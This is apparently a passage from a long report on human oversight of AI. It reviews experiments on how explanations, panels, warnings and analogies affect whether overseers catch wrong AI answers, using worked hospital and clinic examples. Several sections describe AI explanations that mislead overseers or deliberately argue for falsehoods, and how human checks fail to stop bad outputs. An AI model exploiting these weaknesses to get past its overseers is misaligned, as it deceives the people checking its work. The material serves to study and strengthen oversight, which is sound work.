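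Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining an encouraging result. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult exam questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model helped. But in the transcripts, people averaged 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they wrote none. Recchia and colleagues suspect a simpler explanation, that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

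The transcripts are inconclusive, because hard questions may also just lead to longer conversations. But if the suspicion is right, the method worked because people and the model knew different things, and it will help less as models learn more. The method also fails for an overseer with a misconception, who feels sure of the answer and sees no need to ask.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment used questions on law, medicine and an invented language, chosen so that participants would know little about them. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards, while the AI alone scored 75%. In 72 cases, a participant was right even though the AI had answered the question wrong when the researchers tested it before the experiment. In 20 of these, the AI supported the right answer when it talked to the participant. In 40 others, participants caught the AI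 contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. An overseer would find no contradictions to catch in an explanation that is consistently misleading.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The lists did not help, as those who had them scored 73% and the others 74%. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

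Participants' comments help explain why research made them more confident in wrong answers. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. But someone who does not know the subject may not recognize a contradiction, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Recchia and colleagues report in the extended version of their paper that ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer. These ten scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else, but two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment and two scored lower than nearly all of the 106. Their standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw the AI's answer and no list. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the difference in spread is what we would expect if most people who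 saw the AI's answers followed them and so got the same questions wrong.

### Voting and discussion

Hospitals often rely on a panel because one person may be mistaken. Carro and colleagues tested this approach by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. They put the groups together only on paper, after the experiments, and worked out how each group would have voted.

The most accurate method was weighted voting, in which each judge's vote is weighted by their confidence. If two judges choose one answer with confidence of 40 and 45, and the third chooses the other with confidence of 90, the third judge's answer wins by 90 to 85. Weighted votes were right in 45.8% of the groups before the debate and 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028).

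That increase measures the effect of the debate, not of voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, so voting added perhaps four points. Weighting the votes added another three, a difference of two groups out of 72.

Members' starting beliefs mattered far more than the voting rule. After a debate and a weighted vote, groups were right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the false one.

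Weighting judges' answers by confidence makes sense only if confident people are more often right. After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same sample. After a consultancy, people were 16 points more confident but slightly less accurate than before, so weighting could give the most influence to the people the consultant had persuaded.

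Discussion did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A panel's higher confidence after a meeting may therefore reflect only agreement among its members.

The same paper reports that among AI judges, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones. The panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, and those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. The difference was not significant, and it reversed in panels that mixed different models and personalities, so it is poor evidence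 that falsehood is more persuasive than truth.

A stronger result from the same AI panels is that minorities of both kinds conformed. During discussion, 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. People may not behave like copies of Claude, but a hospital can easily collect written votes before anyone speaks.

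### Why five judges may count as two

The usual argument for panels comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when jurors judge separately but from the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows.

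An AI's explanation can play the part of the misleading evidence. Suppose that each member of the hospital panel, judging alone, is as accurate as the whole panel was in the original example: 95% on width cases (80% of the total), 40% on flexibility cases and 84% overall. For five judges, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is each judge's chance of being right. Independent judges have p = 0.84 on every case. For judges who all learned from the pipe analogy, p is 0.95 on width cases and 0.40 on flexibility cases, and the overall result is 0.8 times the first answer plus 0.2 times the second.

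| Judges voting | Independent errors | Same explanation: all cases | Same explanation: flexibility cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 86.3% | 31.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.4% | about 2% |

Five independent judges would be almost 13 points more accurate than one, but five who learned from the same explanation are only about two points more accurate. On flexibility cases, these five are less accurate than one judge, because a vote strengthens whatever most members already believe. A panel of 101 such judges would be less accurate overall than a single member.

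A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives another way to express the loss. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the combined vote is proportional to

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

For n independent judges it would be ε(1 − ε)/n, so K correlated judges are worth

n = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

In the hospital example, ρ = (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.55²) / (0.84 × 0.16) ≈ 0.36, where 0.55 is the gap between the members' accuracy on the two kinds of case. Five members are therefore worth about two independent ones (5 / 2.44). Even this figure overstates the panel's value on flexibility cases, because it averages over all cases.

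AI judges have the same problem, so adding some to the panel does not easily solve it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges shared so many errors that they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Copies of one model can be even worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels made up of a single Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one set of tests. At that level, five judges are worth barely more than one. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single AI judge outperformed the panel because weaker judges with overlapping errors diluted its vote.

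A single AI judge may still be a good addition. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas judged 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But the AI judges may have started with more knowledge about COVID-19, knowledge that would help less with a hospital's own cases.

### Choosing members who make different mistakes

The hospital can improve its panel without finding more accurate people. Suppose it replaces two of the five members with people who learned about circulation in another way and are right on 84% of cases of each kind. Each newcomer is as accurate overall as the person they replace. If the members' errors are otherwise independent, the panel's accuracy on flexibility cases rises from 31.7% to 64.9%, and its overall accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5%.

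Where the members' beliefs came from matters more than how varied their professions are. A nurse, a lawyer and a retired engineer who all learned about circulation from the AI's pipe analogy will probably misjudge the same patients. The hospital could give some members a different explanation, or ask them to reach a view from the patient's record before they see the AI's proposal.

The hospital can also measure how much the members' errors overlap. If two members are each wrong on 16% of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 2.6% of cases (0.16²). If both learned from the pipe analogy, the figure is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6², or 7.4%. On 200 past cases with known outcomes, that is about 15 shared errors instead of 5. Nearly all of the 15 would be flexibility cases, so by reading them the hospital could also learn what its explanation had left out.

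## Measuring and adjusting how much overseers trust the AI

Even if a hospital chooses panel members who make different mistakes, the panel can approve too many of the AI's bad proposals or reject too many good ones. One reason may be that members trust the AI too much or too little. An explanation can change that trust without helping them recognize when the AI is wrong, so the hospital has to measure how well members tell good proposals from bad ones separately from how willing they are to approve proposals.

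### Three measures

In the earlier example of treatment proposals, a panel that heard one adviser accepted 80 of 84 right proposals and 14 of 16 wrong ones. The same 14 mistakes produce two very different percentages:

false acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs = 14/16 ≈ 88%

false trust = wrong outputs accepted / all outputs accepted = 14/94 ≈ 15%

A patient about to receive an approved treatment would want to know the false trust, the chance that the treatment is wrong. The false acceptance rate measures how well the panel protects patients when the AI makes a mistake, and this panel hardly protects them.

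False trust also depends on how good the AI is. If a is the share of the AI's outputs that are right, h the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, and m the false acceptance rate, then

false trust = (1 − a)m / [(1 − a)m + ah]

For an overseer who approves everything, h and m are both 1, and false trust is 1 − a. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this overseer has a false trust of only 5% but a false acceptance rate of 100%.

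Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers usually sort verdicts into groups by how confident people were, then calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where group b contains n_b of the N verdicts. Suppose an overseer gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

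Overseers can have a low calibration error and still hold a misconception. If the members of the panel misled by the pipe analogy always reported 84% confidence, their calibration error would be zero, because 84% of their verdicts are right overall. But they are right in 95% of the cases of one kind, which make up 80% of the total, and in only 40% of the rest. Measuring the error separately for each kind of case and taking the weighted average gives 0.8 × |84 − 95| + 0.2 × |84 − 40| = 17.6 points.

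The false acceptance rate matters most for oversight, because an overseer's job is to stop wrong outputs. The hospital should always report it together with h, since a panel that rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero. Calibration error is most useful for deciding which verdicts to pass to a specialist.

### Five ways to present an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports an experiment with people who mostly could not check the AI's answers. High-school graduates judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four saw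 the answer with either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

The last column of the table shows calculated false trust, assuming the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers.

| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | False trust, AI 50% right | False trust, AI 95% right |
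|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 46% | 60% | 47.3% | 4.5% |
| One-sided argument | 42% | 74% | 43.9% | 4.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 68% | 40.9% | 3.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 49% | 66% | 43.6% | 3.9% |
| Full trace | 46% | 75% | 41.9% | 3.7% |

People who read a one-sided argument accepted 14 percentage points more of the right answers and 4 points more of the wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. People who read both sides also accepted more right answers, but they caught more of the wrong ones.

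According to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in the paper's own figures, false trust was highest for the answer alone. Without an explanation, people did little better than guessing, which would give a false trust of 50%. The one-sided argument lowered false trust but raised the false acceptance rate, so a claim that an explanation "increases trust in wrong answers" is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

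The results don't support the paper's further conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 points, and the gap for the two-sided arguments was also 21 points. The people who read traces were more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, but overall accuracy was 60.4% in both groups.

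All of these differences could be due to chance. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments has a margin of error of about 14 points. The margin is larger if we account for each person making several of these judgments. The direction of the difference is believable, since Recchia and colleagues also found that reading both sides helped people when GPT-4 was wrong.

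Two-sided arguments may not help everyone. On problems that people said they could solve immediately, they judged the answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the answer and 62% when they also read arguments for and against it. These figures probably come from very few judgments, but an overseer who knows a subject well could abandon a correct verdict because of a weak objection.

### When the AI is usually right

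Half of the answers were wrong because the researchers wanted to see differences between the explanations. Those differences would be hard to see with a nearly perfect AI, since even people who trusted it blindly would seldom be wrong. Most organisations would not use an AI that failed half the time, so it is worth working out what the same behaviour would mean with a more accurate one.

Take 2,000 outputs, of which 1,900 are right and 100 are wrong. Overseers who read one-sided arguments would accept 1,406 of the right outputs and 58 of the wrong ones:

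false trust = 58 / (1,406 + 58) ≈ 4.0%

This is less than a tenth of the 43.9% in the experiment, but the panel still lets through 58 of every 100 wrong outputs, as before. A hospital that tracked only false trust might therefore overrate its panel. Without any review, 5% of the outputs in use would be wrong. The review reduces this to 4% but also rejects 494 good outputs.

With two-sided arguments, the overseers would stop 11 more of the wrong outputs but also reject about 120 more of the right ones. This is worthwhile only if letting one wrong output through does more harm than about 11 needless rejections. It probably does when the error involves a dangerous drug, but probably not when it is a misspelling in a reminder message.

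The assumption that people would accept the same share of wrong outputs is optimistic, and the real false acceptance rate could well be higher than 58%. Someone who has seen an AI get 19 out of 20 cases right has less reason to look closely at the next one, and the mistakes a better AI still makes may be harder to spot. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers refused fewer of them as a session went on.

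### More agreement without better decisions

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an AI's written reasons in a real selection process. 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social projects. They made some decisions alone, some with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and the rest with both the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons for it.

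According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, evaluators agreed with GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time when they could not see it, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also saw the reasons. Adding the reasons changed little overall because they mattered only when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of opinion. In those cases, evaluators working alone agreed only 24% of the time. Seeing the recommendation raised this by 20 percentage points, and seeing it with reasons raised it by 32. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of fact, the reasons made no clear difference. GPT-4 swayed experts as much as non-experts.

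The extra agreement did not lead to better choices. Both forms of AI help improved on unaided screening, but recommendations with reasons were no better than those without. Some evidence also suggested that the reasons led evaluators to reject unusual entries with high potential.

Agreement with GPT-4 is not a measure of accuracy here, because the researchers set it to fail more than half of the entries, to match what the organisers wanted, and describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary. Evaluators also had a countdown of two and a half minutes per entry, which left little time to question a well-written paragraph. When evaluators saw GPT-4's reasons, those who clicked through an entry more were more likely to overrule its factual objections. Closer reading may have improved their scrutiny, or people who already disagreed may have looked for support.

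An earlier study used chest X-rays, which had clearer right answers. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 80 images to each of 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. An AI that was right 70% of the time suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. It gave no explanation, a written one, a heat map of the image areas that had influenced it, or both the text and the map.

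Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people with only the text were 7.3 points less accurate than people with both the text and the heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with only the heat map. The text was worst for overseers when the finding was wrong but radiologists had rated the explanation as fairly correct, which is possible because a text can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. In those cases, people with the text were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than people with no explanation.

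The participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose a format by asking its staff would probably have picked written explanations, which misled the participants most.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that argued for something false. The 589 participants rated how true a statement was from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief in false news headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points.

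False explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because someone who already believes a true headline has little room to move up the scale when an AI agrees. The explanations came from GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones, and the experiment measured only immediate effects.

People believed false headlines less when a false explanation's verdict didn't follow from its reasons, though for true headlines the difference was not significant. Overseers should therefore ask whether an AI's conclusion follows from its reasons, but this will not expose an argument whose only flaw is what it leaves out. Feeling well informed didn't protect people either, since those who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation.

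### Long explanations and expressions of doubt

The probabilities an AI assigns to possible answers often give some information about whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these probabilities with how confident people were in the AI's answers after they read its explanations. The experiments had 301 participants and used multiple-choice and trivia questions.

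The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 50% if confidence carries no information and 100% if it separates them perfectly. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The explanations lacked most of the information about reliability that the models' probabilities carried.

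Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence.

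People were much less confident in the AI's answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers picked out the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This is promising, but the researchers selected the cases afterwards and did not test an AI that adjusts its own wording. To use this approach, an organisation would also need access to the model's probabilities or some other tested measure of its confidence.

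Matching the wording did not help people choose better answers themselves, because they didn't know enough. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. An overseer can make better use of a well-placed "I am not sure", since they can send the case to a specialist without knowing the right answer.

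### Plain words and technical words

Overseers will send a case to a specialist only if they think they need one, and an easy text may make them less likely to think so. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues call this the easiness effect of science popularization. Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that they recruited 73 people in Germany with varied educational backgrounds. Participants trusted their own judgment more, and were less keen to consult someone more knowledgeable, after reading articles for a lay audience than after reading ones for experts. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' suggestion that simplified accounts may give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture".

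This fits the second link in the chain, in which people mistake a simple picture for the whole picture. But the sample was small, and articles for laypeople differ from articles for experts in more ways than difficulty. Being more willing to judge without help also does no harm when the judgment is right. The result is a reason to track how often overseers ask for help after an explanation becomes easier to read.

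Making explanations harder would be a mistaken response. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Laypeople noticed that something was missing from circular explanations, such as that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can produce light. They found this explanation more satisfying when it also said that charged leptons collide, although it still explained nothing they could follow. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" had the same effect.

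Participants seem to have assumed that the technical terms filled the gaps in incomplete explanations. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, and it made them less satisfying when it replaced plain words. It also made most explanations harder to understand. An overseer may therefore be satisfied with an explanation because they cannot follow part of it.

Suppose the agent tells the clinic manager, "Deleted appointments stay recoverable because the script maintains referential persistence." In plain words, the manager can recover the appointments because the script keeps them recoverable. Rewriting an explanation without its technical terms is a quick way to check whether it contains a reason. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that people became less satisfied with circular explanations full of jargon after trying to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation.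 Before approving anything, the manager could try to answer "Where would I find Bea's appointment after the script has run?"

### Explanations that are easy to check

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from a task where people could see for themselves whether the explanation was wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

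In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits if they could see the path. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference, perhaps because people could solve those without much help. A written list of the turns, which took a lot of effort to follow, didn't help either. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if checking it is much easier than doing the task. In the most extreme version, the path turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and each probably judged three wrong suggestions, so the result is still consistent with people accepting about 6% of wrong suggestions in general.

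This also helps explain the X-ray study. A heat map shows doctors where on the image to look for the pneumonia themselves, but to check a paragraph they would have to search the whole image. Few of the high-school graduates in the exam experiment could have checked an argument about an integral.

However, making an explanation easier to check only helps overseers who can recognize when it fails the check. Everyone knows that a path cannot go through a wall, but a panel member who thinks of blood vessels as rigid pipes would not notice that an argument leaves out stiff arteries.

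Explaining an AI's answers may not greatly improve people's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Neither explanations from the AI nor information about its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

That average probably combines opposite effects, since some explanations help people check an answer and others only persuade them to accept it. Most of the results also concern overall performance, which may not change when an explanation leads people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Kayser and colleagues also found no overall difference, even though the written explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

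What did matter was whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. One research team in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
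| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. This is discouraging for oversight, because many overseers know less than the system they oversee. But an average over ordinary cases is weak evidence about rare and dangerous mistakes, and stopping those may be worth a small loss of overall accuracy.

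### Finding out whether a change is an improvement

An organisation that wants to adjust its overseers' trust has to measure the false acceptance rate, which is hard when the AI makes few mistakes. If the hospital reviews 200 past proposals from an AI that is right 95% of the time, it will find about ten wrong ones. If the panel accepted five of those, the estimated false acceptance rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%, which is too wide to be useful.

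The hospital therefore needs to plant wrong proposals among the real ones, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients. To compare two kinds of explanation, it would need about 310 judgments of wrong proposals for each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between one-sided and two-sided arguments (58% against 47%). A smaller organisation could look only for large differences, or pool its results with others that use the same system.

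The clinic manager's results illustrate how to read the figures. Suppose the manager accepts 90% of good scripts and 60% of faulty ones, and the clinic considers two remedies:

| | Good scripts accepted | Faulty scripts accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| After a general warning that the AI makes mistakes | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| When the agent shows `appointments` before and after a test run | 90% | 25% | 65 points |

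The warning makes the manager more cautious about all scripts without making it easier to spot the faulty ones. That may still be worthwhile if faulty scripts do serious damage, but the test run is clearly better because it lets the manager see when a script deletes the wrong appointments.

The clinic should also look at which faulty scripts the manager still accepts. If it planted 40 and the manager accepted 10, those 10 might include every script that depends on `backup` being a separate copy, because the test run shows only `appointments` and gives the manager no reason to doubt `backup`. The false acceptance rate for those scripts would still be 100%, and correcting the manager's belief about `backup` would help more than making the manager trust the agent less.

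## Preventing and correcting misconceptions

If the clinic manager believes that `backup` is a separate copy, someone has to correct that belief. It would be better to explain the script without creating it. Some remedies come before the explanation, some change the explanation itself, and others correct the misconception afterwards. The remedy that takes the least effort is a warning.

### Warning overseers that the AI makes mistakes

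In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) reused their task with pictures of dark and light cells, in which people had kept making a biased AI's errors after they stopped receiving its recommendations. This time, some participants read a warning first. In the first experiment, with 175 students, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, it was a general reminder that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

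| Errors on the pictures the AI got wrong | With the AI: warned | With the AI: not warned | After the AI had gone: warned | After the AI had gone: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. People who had an AI and a warning made about eight times as many errors as people who worked without an AI, who misclassified 4% of the same pictures.

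The results after the AI was removed are more encouraging, though the paper's argument about the third experiment is weak. Vicente and Matute point out that the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Pooling all three experiments gives more convincing evidence, with a reduction of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 17).

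Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. In the first experiment, people who read "80% correct" made more errors than those who read "20% wrong", but the difference was not significant. The advice is still easy to follow, since both sentences are equally quick to read. The warnings also didn't make people noticeably worse on pictures where the AI was right, but on harder tasks they could lead overseers to reject good proposals.

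Warnings had no clear effect on how people classified ambiguous pictures after the AI was removed. So warnings may lead people to copy particular errors less often without stopping them from applying a wrong rule to new cases. The hospital panel could know that 20% of the AI's proposals are bad and still have no reason to consider stiff arteries.

### Adding analogies that correct one another

Spiro and colleagues use muscle fibres to show how further analogies can correct a misleading one. Inside a fibre, tiny arms called cross-bridges reach from one filament to its neighbour, pull, let go and grip again further along. This draws the neighbouring filaments towards the middle, and the fibre shortens. In the rowing-crew analogy, the cross-bridges are the oars. Each further analogy adds something the earlier ones lack.

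| Analogy | What it gets across | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing crew | Many small arms pull back and forth | The pull is towards the middle |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The pull is towards the middle | Cross-bridges grip what they pull, while oars slip through water |
| Turnbuckle, a sleeve that draws two rods together as it turns | The parts move inwards without changing length, and only so far | The separate arms, and how far a fibre can stretch |
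| Finger trap, a woven tube that narrows when pulled | A fibre gets thinner as it stretches, up to a limit | Whatever produces the force |
| Galley on which someone calls out which rowers should pull | Only some of the arms work at any moment | How the arms get their energy |

The two facing crews can replace the single crew without losing anything useful. The learner has to keep the crews alongside the turnbuckle, though, because the turnbuckle has no arms. To make this manageable, Spiro and colleagues suggest displaying only the pictures that suit the question. For a question about a stretched fibre, the learner would see the finger trap with the two crews drawn over it.

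Spiro and colleagues had not completed formal tests of this method and relied on their informal experience with it. Five analogies also take much longer to explain than one and give the reader more to confuse. An overseer rarely needs all five, so whoever writes the explanation can stop adding analogies once the remaining gaps would not change the overseer's verdict. Sometimes a better analogy can replace a bad one without making the explanation longer. For heart failure, Spiro and colleagues suggest a dying car battery instead of a saggy balloon, because a battery loses power without having been stretched.

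### Building a bridge from something the overseer understands

A better analogy may not help someone who is sure of the wrong answer, because they may not accept that it applies. Brown and Clement (1989), in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*, studied four tutoring sessions with students who believed they understood the subject. They propose starting from an *anchor*, a case that the student already judges correctly, and using *bridging analogies*, which are intermediate cases, to move towards the difficult one.

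For the clinic manager, the anchor could be a patient whom some staff call William and others call Bill. If William moves house, Bill's address changes too. The bridge could be a paper list on the wall that some staff call the rota and others call the schedule. Crossing Bea off the rota obviously crosses her off the schedule. This closely resembles a script in which `appointments` and `backup` are two names for one list.

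Two of the four sessions noticeably changed the student's ideas, and Brown and Clement compared them with the other two to draw up a preliminary list of what success requires. Besides an anchor and a bridge, the student may need to work through the analogy in conversation instead of reading it, and to come away with a new picture of how the difficult case works. Four sessions are too few to establish these conditions. The method also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find out what the overseer already gets right and then talk through the analogy with them. It makes most sense for an overseer who keeps failing the same conflict cases.

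### Pairing an explanation with one that fills its gaps

Some gaps in an explanation need a second explanation of a different kind. In their 2025 framework for *complementary explanations*, Xuan and colleagues first list what an explanation leaves open and which of those gaps readers are likely to fill wrongly. They then look for a second explanation that fills those gaps and shares enough with the first for readers to connect the two.

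They give the example of an AI that predicts heart attacks. A chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk, and the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A second explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction, such as lower blood pressure combined with more exercise. On its own, this explanation could suggest that cholesterol matters less than blood pressure and exercise, but the chart corrects that. Both describe only the AI's prediction, so neither shows what would prevent a heart attack.

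The framework expresses the value of the second explanation as a difference:

new information in Y = total information in Y − information Y shares with X

If Y mostly repeats X, the reader does extra work for little benefit. If they share nothing, the reader may be unable to combine them. The formula is useful for thinking about the choice but can't determine it, because the paper offers only rough measures of the amount of information, such as length or the number of factors shown.

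Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested the framework on people. The closest test is the later Explanation Navigator experiment, in which supplying the missing information helped people more than just stating an explanation's limits.

### Answering the mistake a reader is likely to make

An explanation can also address a particular mistake before the reader makes it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this with 628 people, who had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates and added in its explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

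The researchers produced such explanations in four steps:

1. They collected choices that laypeople had made without help.
2. From these they built a simple model of how much weight people give to a character's goals, fitness and preferences. It predicted the choice, other than the AI's, that people were most likely to make.
3. They compared that choice with the AI's, using weights learned from an expert, to find where each was better.
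4. A language model, GPT-4, put the differences into words.

Participants took a short test, worked through 14 cases and then took another test without help. After adjusting for first-test scores, people who had seen the likely mistake got 47% right on the second test, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had worked without an AI. The eight-point advantage over one-sided explanations was significant (p = 0.02). People who had seen the AI's choice contrasted with a random alternative got 41%, so predicting the right mistake may matter, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.09).

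The explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. However, in those cases the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, and usually worse, so the comparison did not help people find the right answer. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the alternative were correct.

Despite the paper's title, the model predicted people's choices, not the beliefs behind them. Someone might choose resistance training because they misunderstand pilates or because they skipped the word "flexible". The second test also came straight after the practice. The explanations were no longer than ordinary ones because they covered only the differences, but the organisation needs a record of what people choose without help. A hospital that has already tested its panel with conflict cases has such a record.

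### Holding back the recommendation

Readers may skim an explanation if the answer is next to it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. A simulated AI that was always right offered a short explanation, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Later questions tested whether people had learned the fact.

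The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement. If someone's score rose, it was

learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. In each experiment, the same people also answered some questions with no help from the AI and learned only whether they had been right.

| What the AI showed | People | Learning with the AI | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" alone |
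|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
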